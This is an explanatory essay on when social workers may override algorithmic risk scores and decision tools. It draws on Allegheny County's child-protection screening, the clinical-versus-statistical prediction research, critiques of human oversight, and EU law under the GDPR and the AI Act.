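# Professional authority to override algorithmic recommendations in public-sector social work

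## Decision tools in social work and what it means to override one

Social workers in public agencies decide whether to investigate a report about a child, how much home care an older person will receive, and whether a disabled adult qualifies for support. Many agencies now give them a decision-support tool, which is software or a scored checklist whose output informs a decision that a person makes. The tool's output on a single case is called a recommendation, and it may be a score, a category, a proposed action or a drafted text. Agencies usually state that the practitioner has the final say. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a Pennsylvania county's public description of the software used by its child-protection hotline, presents the tool as a support for professional judgment and not a replacement for it. Professional authority to override is the power to make a decision that differs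 from the tool's recommendation. Even when a policy grants this power, practitioners may be unable to use it because of the law, the software or their workload.

### One report, from the call to the decision

*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018) follows one such decision in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. In late November 2016, a preschool teacher called the hotline. A three-year-old girl had described a man, a friend of her mother's, bleeding and shaking on the floor of her home, and the teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The call screener, Timothy Byrne, searched the department's database and found allegations going back to 2008, including parental substance abuse, domestic violence, medical neglect and sexual abuse by an uncle. Investigators had substantiated none of them. The new claim did not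 meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker to the home.

The county's predictive model, in use only since that August, gave the family a score of 19 out of 20, in the top 5 percent for risk of future abuse and neglect. Byrne had been sceptical, but because of the score he and his supervisor decided to open an investigation, known as screening the report in, rather than screen it out, which would have closed it without one. A caseworker then had 24 hours to see the children.

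She found a home with little furniture and no beds, but there was food in the refrigerator, the appliances worked and the three children reported no worries about their mother. On that evidence the score looked like a false alarm. Two months later the mother's treatment centre told the caseworker that the mother had failed her last three drug tests, and the department obtained a judge's authorisation to remove the children. If Byrne had followed his first impression and screened the case out, the department would probably never have received those test results, and his decision might have looked sound for years. An agency learns much less about the families it screens out, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether an override was sound.

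Other counties divide the work differently. In the Colorado county that *Sibyl* (2021) describes, a supervisor screens in the most urgent reports at once, and a team that sees the risk score reviews most of the others the next day. The county in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a similar tool, also uses a team, led by at least one supervisor. The people with authority to depart from a score may therefore never have spoken to the caller.

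### What the practitioner sees

To complete a scored checklist, a practitioner answers set questions about a family. The answers carry points, and the total determines which band the family falls into. Structured Decision Making, which Los Angeles County's child-welfare department (DCFS) describes as a comprehensive decision support system, includes such checklists. In California, its family risk assessment classifies families as low, moderate, high or very high risk, and the software pairs the risk level with a recommendation to close the case or open it for services. The worker knows every item and can see which answers produced the result.

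A predictive risk model needs far less from the practitioner. The software draws on records the agency already holds and returns a number or a label. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that those records run to hundreds of data elements per call in Allegheny County, where the model condenses them into one score. The staff who use the score cannot trace it back to its causes. Even Hurley, who spent 18 months on his investigation and had access to the county's files, could not say for certain which facts about the family had produced its score of 19.

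In a rule-based classification of need, the practitioner fills in what resembles a checklist, and fixed rules turn the answers into a class that determines how much support the person gets. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool does this for older people. Such rules express a policy about who should receive what, and they need not predict anything. A bad result may therefore come from the policy even when every fact about the person is right.

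Drafting tools, the newest kind, use generative AI to transcribe conversations or to write case notes, summaries and assessments. Their output is prose and may not include a score to reject, so practitioners override it by rewriting or discarding the text. It is also harder to notice that a fluent draft has left something out than to notice a score they disagree with.

An agency may use several tools at once. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. They found four algorithms in daily use, covering trauma care, the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking, among other areas.

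### What counts as an override

An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the tool's recommendation or from the default, the action that follows unless someone changes it. The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff override, and the concordance rate is the share they follow.

Allegheny County's current arrangement shows why an override has to be defined exactly. According to Allegheny County (2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 puts the report under a "high-risk protocol", and the software presets the decision to screen in. A score of 1 to 12 presets it to screen out if all the children are at least seven. Intake supervisors may change either setting, so a call screener who disagrees with the preset has not overridden it until a supervisor acts. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening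 Tool* (2019) explains that an earlier version also left staff free to decide, since a flag for automatic screen-in did not oblige anyone to screen the report in.

A score of 15 triggers neither protocol, so the screener sees a number with no recommended action. A screener who screens the report out may have ignored the number, or weighed it and found other facts more important, but has not overridden a recommendation. When there is a recommendation, a screener who never looks at it and reaches the same result by chance will appear in the records as having followed it. Concordance measures only whether the decision matches the recommendation, so it can't show whether the screener used it.

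Correcting a tool's input differs from overriding its result. Suppose the database had attached the allegations about the uncle to the wrong family. A worker who fixes the record and runs the tool again may then follow the new result exactly, whereas a worker who overrides the tool leaves its result in place and decides otherwise. In practice, staff can deliberately make the two hard to tell apart. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) observe in *Automated Discretion* that officials whose decisions had passed to software could still manipulate the information they entered until they got the outcome they wanted. The agency's records would then show full agreement with the software, although the official had in effect decided the case.

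Escalating a case to a manager transfers the decision, and the result is an override only if the manager departs from the recommendation. Agencies often require workers to escalate a case before an override can take effect. In California's risk assessment, a worker who thinks the scored level is too low must write down the reasons and get a supervisor's approval before the level changes. If the supervisor refuses, the original level stands, and a count of overrides will not include the attempt.

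The person affected by a decision usually appeals after it is made, and must know there is something to contest. Families reported to a child-protection hotline seldom do. The Associated Press reported that Allegheny County does not tell families or their lawyers the scores, and according to *Better Together?*, families often never learn that someone reported them if staff screen out the report. At that stage, the practitioner is almost the only check on the tool.

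The consequences of an override also depend on its direction. A worker overrides upward by choosing more intervention or support than the tool recommended, for example by screening in a report with a very low score, and downward by choosing less. In child protection, a mistaken upward override puts a family through a needless investigation, and a mistaken downward one leaves a child without protection. In adult care, the person seeking support usually wants the upward override, which costs the agency money.

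Agencies do not always let workers override a tool in both directions. In California's risk assessment, a worker may raise the scored risk level by one step but never lower it. The worker can still depart from the recommended action in either direction. For example, they may leave a high-risk case unopened if they record an explanation, such as that the family refused voluntary services and the agency will not go to court. A count of changed ratings alone would therefore miss every downward override.

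### Where discretion sits

Discretion is the freedom that law and policy leave a practitioner to choose between courses of action. Most later writing on it draws on Lipsky's account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers and social workers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or sanctions. They have too many cases and too few resources, so they devise routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines and decisions, taken together, effectively become the policy.

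Managers try to narrow that discretion with rules, but Lipsky doubted that they could remove it, because much of the work is too complicated to set out in advance and calls for a response to the particular person. He added that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, which helps to make the welfare state legitimate. He wrote that society was not prepared to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats".

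His examples show staff regaining discretion by working around rules, which got patients treated in one case and helped to defeat racial integration in another. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission, so doctors apparently listed them that way. When the system began to allow outpatient care, the number in the pre-admission category at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months. In Boston, the housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 to integrate its projects racially by offering applicants only the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff stretched the exceptions and tipped off the applicants they preferred, and the plan failed.

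Writing about British social work in 2004, Evans and Harris argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* that discretion is neither good nor bad in itself and comes in degrees, so one has to assess it situation by situation. They also thought that more rules may create more discretion. Lipsky's description of welfare departments suggests that this happens because someone has to choose which regulations to apply when they are voluminous and contradictory.

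Software may limit officials' discretion where rulebooks failed to. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how student grants were automated in the Netherlands. Officials had once decided each application on its circumstances, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the steps before. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Under a 1986 law, clerks merely typed in the forms and the computer decided. Officials could no longer override the computer before it issued a decision, and they assessed a case only if the student lodged an objection.

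Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the fully automated one a system-level bureaucracy. In their account, as automation increases, discretion passes to the designers, lawyers and managers who decide what a vague term in the statute will mean in code. Their decisions can be wrong. A Dutch court, for example, rejected the way the student-grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses.

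This history applies only partly to social work. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process large numbers of formalised transactions, and in their 2020 update Zouridis and colleagues expressly make no claim about social work, although they see some of the same trends there. A hotline screener still hears the call and weighs it. The point about designers does apply, because somebody in Allegheny County chose 18 as the threshold and 16 as the age limit, and those choices determine in advance which reports will need an override.

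Keeping a person in the decision introduces other errors, including those caused by automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability deserves. Bovens and Zouridis cite a Dutch study from 2000 in which most errors arose where an expert system supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, by contrast, frontline staff mostly combined tools with their own judgment, some avoided them, and few deferred to them. Interviews are weak evidence of this, since people who defer may not notice that they do.

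Selective adherence means following a recommendation when it fits what one already believes and disregarding it otherwise. A screener might accept a high score for a family she already distrusts but disregard the same score for a family that resembles her own. Her override rate would look the same as a careful professional's.

### Four questions for the evidence

The law clearly permits staff to override the tool for some reports. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) describes a category of reports, covering neglect, truancy and parental substance use, that call-screening staff may investigate or screen out at their discretion. This category made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017. Where a statute requires an investigation, staff must investigate even if the score is low or their professional opinion is against it.

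Software design affects whether workers can override a result and how easily. The Dutch clerks who typed in grant forms had no way to change the result in the software. Allegheny County's supervisors can change the decision, but it reaches them already filled in, and changing it takes more effort than accepting it.

Practitioners also have little time to check a recommendation. Call screeners in Hurley's account had an hour at most to decide and usually took half of that. In the Colorado county, *Sibyl* records one to two minutes of discussion per report. That is too little time to audit a family's history, but the practitioner may have information that the model lacks. The researchers who built Allegheny County's tool worked from what the county knew about each family before an allegation arrived, so the most likely basis for a good override is what the screener has just heard on the call.

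An employer may not back a worker who overrides a tool. By the time Hurley's article appeared, the county was rebuilding its tool and planned to give screeners and supervisors less discretion to override it. Erin Dalton, one of the two officials overseeing the work, complained that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation and not on the child's risk a year or two ahead. "They call it clinical decision-making," she told Hurley. "I call it someone's opinion." She and the screeners disagreed partly about what a screening decision is for. A screener who disagrees with her managers about this can expect to have to defend her overrides even when the policy allows them.

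## Arguments for and against letting practitioners override

Dalton's disagreement with her screeners is part of a debate psychologists have had since the 1920s about how best to make predictions about a person from a set of facts. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines the facts the same way every time. Most overrides of a risk score replace a statistical prediction with a clinical one, so how accurate each method has been matters to any agency deciding how freely to allow overrides.

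### The case for limits

The main argument for limiting overrides is that experts seldom forecast better than a formula. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), begin with a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists who also made forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

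Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical method did as well or better in all of them. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 such studies, covering medical, psychological and social forecasts, and the experts included social workers. The statistical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the statistical method.

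Agencies often say that they combine the tool with professional judgment and so need not choose between them. Grove and Meehl reply that an agency must still choose when the two disagree, because it can't both screen a report in and screen it out.

Defenders of limits also argue that families in the same circumstances should get the same decision. A formula always returns the same output for the same input, while people weigh the same facts differently from one another and from one day to the next. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inconsistency explains many, perhaps most, of the cases in which an expert departs from a formula, and that the expert has often noticed nothing special. Overrides can bring the variation back. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research finding that judges in American criminal courts differed so widely in how far they followed risk scores that the scores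 rarely produced the expected fall in incarceration. Consistency is worth less, though, if the formula is flawed, because it will then make the same mistake about every family of a certain kind.

The remaining premise is that unchecked overrides reintroduce bias. The same review cites a 2019 study by Albright, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in incarceration. This is good evidence about those judges, but it does not settle the question for child protection, where screeners in Allegheny County made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the tool alone would have produced.

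### Facts the tool cannot see

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for overriding. Suppose a formula gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he is immobilised in a hip cast with a broken leg. Nobody would stick to the formula. Its designers left out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect a sizeable share of cases.

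Child protection has its own "broken-leg" cases, in which a professional learns a fact that clearly undermines the model's prediction. Suppose a caller says that a man hit a child last week, and the model counts his long record towards the family's score, but the screener discovers that he has been in prison for a month. The screener can check that fact, and it rules him out as the person who hit the child. Grove and Meehl think most professional overrides lack these two features. The parole board or therapist relies on an impression that may be mistaken, and on an unmeasured link between that impression and future behaviour.

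Practitioners' extra information is a reason to let them override a tool only if the information bears strongly on the outcome and they can interpret it reliably. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout limit their claim that statistical rules are superior to cases where the rule and the expert use "the same evidence". But in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the experts had all the formula's information and more. In one 1943 study, a formula predicted students' college grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. Counsellors saw both, along with other test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and they interviewed each student. Their predictions were about as good as the formula's for women and worse for men.

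Grove and Meehl also argue that experts can't usually be right when they disagree with a formula. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and they aren't. Strictly, this follows only for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. Where the two methods tied, the experts must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

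The authors concede that deliberate broken-leg overrides may be right more often than not. The studies mix these overrides with a larger number of disagreements that come from weighing information inconsistently, and in 1996 the authors knew of no study that had separated the two. If the deliberate overrides are usually right, discouraging them would make decisions worse. The authors provisionally advised letting experts depart from a formula but setting a high threshold for doing so.

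### How often an override has to be right

The same arithmetic shows why an agency learns little from counting overrides. Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and workers override 150 of its recommendations. Each case has only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision and overriding a right one removes one. If *c* of the overrides are correct, the number of correct decisions is 800 + *c* − (150 − *c*), or 650 + 2*c*.

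| Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that spoil a sound recommendation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 83% |
| 75 | 75 | 80% |
| 60 | 90 | 77% |
| 30 (overrides fall at random) | 120 | 71% |

The override rate is 15 percent in every row, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell whether overrides make decisions better or worse. Even workers with some skill at spotting errors may lower accuracy. Only a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, so workers who are right in 60 of 150 overrides do twice as well as chance, but they still lower accuracy from 80 to 77 percent.

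Overrides have less room to help when the tool is more accurate. If the tool were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, 150 overrides would reduce accuracy from 95 to 90 percent even if they corrected all 50 errors, because the other 100 would replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

### When one mistake does more harm than the other

Accuracy treats every error as equally bad, which few people would accept in child protection. Let *q* be the chance that the recommendation in a particular case is wrong, given everything the worker knows. Let *Ct* be the cost of following a wrong recommendation and *Cw* the cost of a mistaken override. Following the tool then has an expected cost of *q* × *Ct*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *Cw*. The worker should override when the second figure is smaller than the first, which means when

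*q* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Ct*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, an override is justified when the worker's probability of being right is above 0.5, the standard Grove and Meehl use when they ask whether experts are right more often than not. Now suppose that missing a child who needs protection is four times as harmful as an unneeded investigation. A worker who wants to screen in against the tool risks an unneeded investigation, with a harm of 1, to avoid a missed case, with a harm of 4, so the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A worker who wants to screen out against the tool risks a missed case to avoid an unneeded investigation, so the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. California's rule that a worker may raise a family's scored risk level but never lower it fits a ratio of this kind.

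Overrides can lower accuracy and still reduce harm if one type of error is worse than the other. If the workers who were right in 60 of 150 overrides were always screening in reports that the tool would have screened out, they prevented 60 missed cases, worth 240 units of harm, and added 90 unneeded investigations, worth 90 units. Total harm therefore fell by 150 units, even though accuracy also fell. If all 150 overrides instead screened out reports that the tool would have screened in, they spared 60 families an investigation but missed 90 children, which increased total harm by 300 units.

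A threshold of 0.2 is harder to reach than it may look, because *q* has to reflect the tool's track record. Suppose 2 percent of the reports it labels low-risk need investigation. To raise that figure to 20 percent, the worker needs information that is about twelve times as likely to turn up in a family the tool has labelled wrongly as in one it has labelled correctly. A caller's account might be that informative, but a vague sense of unease probably isn't.

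Counting a missed case as four times as bad as an unneeded investigation is a judgment about how much intrusion into families is acceptable to protect children. People disagree about that judgment, and no risk score contains it. Saxena argues in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2023), based on caseworkers' notes, that the child-welfare system itself puts families at risk, because caseworkers over-surveil parents and leave them little say in decisions. If an unneeded investigation is half as bad as a missed case, the threshold for screening in against the tool's recommendation rises from one-fifth to one-third.

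People who favour limits can accept all this and still object to each screener choosing her own ratio. An agency that openly sets one ratio for everyone treats families more equally, and the public can challenge its choice. That argument seems right for the general ratio. But an investigation may do unusual harm to a particular family, such as one where the mother has fled a violent partner and will stop asking for help if officials arrive at her door. A worker who knows this has a reason to depart from the recommendation even if she accepts both the forecast and the agency's usual ratio.

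A practitioner may also think that the forecast concerns the wrong outcome. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that the original Allegheny model made two estimates for each child: the chance of a future placement outside the home and the chance of another referral to the hotline. The screener saw only the highest result for any child in the report. Another referral means only that somebody called again, not that a child was harmed. Saxena finds a general mismatch between risk as the tools calculate it from administrative data and risk as the profession understands it. Tools favour what is easy to quantify about individual clients, and a single estimate cannot reflect how a family's risks change over time.

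### What officials owe the person

Practitioners often object that statistics describe groups, whereas they must do right by an individual. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds. If the physician who recommended it replied that the patient was unique and percentages were irrelevant, the patient would be right to be annoyed. The success rate is the best guide available, even to someone who will have the operation only once.

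This is convincing as a point about prediction, although Grove and Meehl admit a difficulty. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, so no single figure is *the* risk for one family. The reply also leaves out part of what the practitioners mean. Unlike a patient offered the operation, a family cannot refuse an investigation. Before using that power, officials arguably owe the family a chance to explain and reasons specific to its case. A tool's good average record doesn't fulfil that duty. A supervisor or an appeal body might fulfil it better than the front-line worker, but in hotline screening the family usually doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

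Accountability is another reason to let practitioners override recommendations. Someone should be able to explain a decision and answer for it. A worker who had no power to decide otherwise can report what the software recommended, but she can't justify it as her own decision.

### Molly's reasons

Thea Snow, then at the innovation foundation Nesta, imagined a London social worker called Molly in *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on the UK government blog Supporting Families. Molly answers calls about children's welfare and decides which ones need further investigation. Snow describes four ways Molly might use a decision-support tool, and in two of them Molly escalates a case that the tool has rated low-risk.

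In one of Snow's two examples, a child has missed a week of school without explanation. Molly telephones the mother, who is wildly erratic. Molly can recall only a few parents who seemed so unstable in her 20 years of work with families, and she thinks it highly likely that the mother is in the early stages of acute psychosis. Snow presents this as sound expert intuition about something too rare for a statistical tool to pick up. In the other example, a neighbour has heard shouting, slamming doors and crying children for three days. Molly sends the case for a face-to-face assessment because she had heard that morning about a child who died after staff decided that similar reports needed no investigation. Snow calls this recall bias.

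The agency's records would show a low-risk output and a decision to escalate in both cases. Snow gives each explanation its own facts, which makes the two easier to tell apart than they would be in practice. If Molly had heard about the death on the morning she telephoned the erratic mother, she might not know herself which of the two had led her to escalate.

Neither case meets Grove and Meehl's standard for a "broken leg" exception. Molly is diagnosing psychosis over the telephone, and even a correct diagnosis would leave it uncertain whether the child was in danger. But if wrongly following the tool is four times as bad as wrongly overriding it, a one-in-five chance that the tool is wrong is enough to justify an override. Behaviour that she has met only a few times in two decades could plausibly raise the chance that far. The death of another child shouldn't raise it much, because it is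 almost no evidence about the family the neighbour is describing. Escalating in response to that death might still turn out to be correct, so the outcome of one case is a poor test of the reasoning behind it.

In Snow's other two versions, Molly does not make a considered override. In one, a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks, the tool rates her low-risk, and Molly closes the case despite her misgivings. A ban on overrides would force every worker in her position to do the same. In the other, Molly ignores the tool because she trusts her 15 years of experience more than a computer. The studies provide little support for this, since experience did not help experts catch up with the formula.

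Snow recommends giving staff more control to counter that last attitude. She writes that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, and that the American military abandoned expensive decision tools that its commanders weren't using. This is a practical argument for allowing overrides, because some workers who aren't allowed to reject a recommendation openly will ignore it. To counter biased reasoning, she suggests asking a colleague to argue the other side. That might help with the shouting parents, but only if Molly tells her colleague what she heard that morning.

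### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have asked too much of people like Molly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. He concludes that the promise of human oversight reassures the public, which lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial tools without fixing them and lets both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

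Arithmetic supports his worry about bad tools. Suppose a tool is right in only 600 of 1,000 cases, and the agency defends it by pointing to its skilled staff, whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time. To correct all 400 errors, the staff would have to make about 667 overrides, and about 267 of those would replace correct recommendations with wrong ones. Accuracy would rise to 73 percent, still below that of the better tool without overrides.

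Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval.

When a technical fault gave Allegheny County's screeners some wrong scores, they were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. This is the most direct evidence that at least some workers can do part of what Green doubts they can. "Unable" may also be too strong a word, because whether workers catch errors depends on their working conditions. A worker with two minutes and only a score may miss an error that she would catch with an hour and the case file.

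Institutional review also has a gap. A committee that approves a tool in January cannot know that in June the software will count the record of a man who is in prison, so somebody has to notice this when the call comes in. Green's proposal allows for such a person, as long as the agency has evidence that the arrangement works. His argument is therefore much stronger against using the right to override as an excuse for a weak tool than against the right itself.

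### Who takes the blame

A worker who has the final say may also take the blame for a system she barely controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Holding the nearest human operator responsible for a failure similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the automated system handed control back to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems like this one. Alarms sounded, sometimes just as a pilot made the right correction, and the controls gave neither pilot a way to feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. American news coverage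 concentrated on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew about the sensor fault and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

Elish points to an American regulation that makes the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Agencies give social workers much the same authority over their decisions. A worker can then be blamed for a child's death whether she overrode a high score, because the override is on file, or followed a low one, because the agency can say the decision was hers.

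Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised event, as many child deaths are. When a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. The public heard about those accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already established the cause. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so her cases do not show that a court would hold a social worker responsible.

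One could also reply that a social worker isn't in a pilot's position. A hotline screener may have up to an hour, a supervisor to consult and a caller to question. If she really can investigate and decide, she should bear some of the responsibility. On this view, Elish's argument is a reason not to give workers responsibility without the time, information and power to exercise it. Taking away the override would spare the worker undeserved blame, but it would also stop the person best placed to catch a mistake from correcting it.

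Fear of blame can lead workers to follow recommendations they disagree with. A worker might normally screen out a report against the tool's recommendation if she is at least 80 percent sure that the family doesn't need an investigation. If the blame she expects for a mistaken override makes a missed case count twice as heavily in her decision, that threshold rises to about 89 percent, and she will approve some investigations that she believes families don't need. Her employer could bring the threshold back down by judging her override on what she knew at the time rather than on what later happened to the child.

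## What the law allows and requires

An employer can support a worker's override only if the law allows one. Some laws require an agency to have a person who can depart from the tool's recommendation. Many more let the agency decide without specifying whether its staff or its software should make the decision. Others fix the result, either by tying it to certain facts or, as in Australia's aged-care legislation, by prescribing how assessment answers determine a class of support. An agency can be subject to more than one of these kinds of law at once, so a worker's authority may vary from case to case.

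### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone home care would meet this threshold, and opening a child-protection investigation very probably would too. Agencies could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result, since the decision would then not be based "solely" on automated processing.

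The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that way out much narrower in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a woman whose loan application was turned down after SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which facts it had counted or how heavily. It added that the lenders who received its scores made the actual decisions. An agency makes much the same argument when it describes its risk score as mere support for professional judgment.

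The Court rejected the argument that only the bank had made a decision. It held that a "decision" can include the calculation of a probability if the result significantly affects the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, and that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its calculation to the woman, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not have the information.

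Once Article 22 applies, the automated decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it, even if nobody complains. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and legislation. An agency deciding whether to investigate a family could hardly rely on a contract or consent, so it would need legislation that authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. They must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive categories. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". Recitals help courts to interpret the articles but are not binding on their own. Even so, this one would be an obstacle for a member state that wanted software alone to screen reports about children.

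Article 22 does not always require a person who can override the tool before the decision takes effect, because a parliament may authorise full automation and offer human intervention afterwards to people who ask for it. In hotline screening, intervention on request would be a poor substitute, because a family that does not know about the report cannot ask.

Lending also differs from social work. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, points out that the judgment depended on a factual finding about how regularly banks refused people with low scores. If staff at a child-protection agency screened out half the families with high scores, it would be hard to call the score determining. The Court also stressed that three parties were involved. A council that buys scores from a company is in a similar position to the bank. A county that builds and runs its own model already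 holds the information that the bank lacked, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker. The question then is whether the county's own employee really took part in the decision, which the Court did not have to settle for the bank's staff.

A later case strengthened the right to an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU held that a person in her position is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The right belongs to the person affected, not the worker, but an agency that must be able to explain a score to a parent has little excuse for withholding the explanation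 from the employee who is supposed to check it.

### The AI Act's power to disregard the output

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a legal right to override. Under Article 14(4)(d), the provider that develops a system the Act classes as high-risk must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it decide not to use it in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

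Together these provisions would outlaw a screen that gives an overseer no way to reject the result. They would also make it harder for an agency to blame a worker it had never trained. But Article 14 requires these features only "as appropriate and proportionate", and neither article sets a minimum time per case or gives every staff member a right to override. An agency could probably comply by giving that power to supervisors alone, as Allegheny County does with its presets, provided the supervisors can use it in practice.

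Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its purpose, and Annex III of the Act lists the relevant purposes. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly, listing long-term care, social assistance, housing support and childcare among the services and treating the level of support as part of eligibility. A tool that only makes recommendations to a case handler is still high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for agencies and developers, includes software that ranks older people for a limited supply of home-care hours.

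An agency cannot avoid the high-risk classification by promising that a person will check the system's output. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, explains that human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it does not change what the system is for. The agency must provide human involvement, among other things, because the system is high-risk.

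Some drafting tools may avoid the high-risk duties. The Commission's examples exempt software that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the case handler was present and can check the summary. The exemption is based on the assumption that the output supports the decision without being decisive. A tool that also proposed how much care the applicant should get would be evaluating eligibility, which point 5(a) covers.

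Older tools, such as a checklist with fixed points or a table that turns assessment answers into a class of support, may fall outside the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system requires the software to infer how to produce its output, and the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR has no such limit, because adding up points by computer is still automated processing. A person classified by fixed rules might therefore have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR but none under the AI Act, even if those rules leave staff less discretion than a predictive model would.

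The largest uncertainty is whether point 5(a) covers child-protection scores. The Commission's draft discusses services that people apply for or receive, and that help them to participate in society or improve their standard of living. An investigation is not obviously such a service, since families do not apply for one and most do not want one. The draft does not mention child-protection scores among its examples for point 5(a), though the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the page that introduces the documents, states that the examples are not exhaustive. But an investigation often leads to family support, and a score that determined who was offered that support would come much closer to evaluating eligibility. No court has settled the question, but point 5(a) probably covers a score for allocating family support and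 not one used only to decide whom to investigate.

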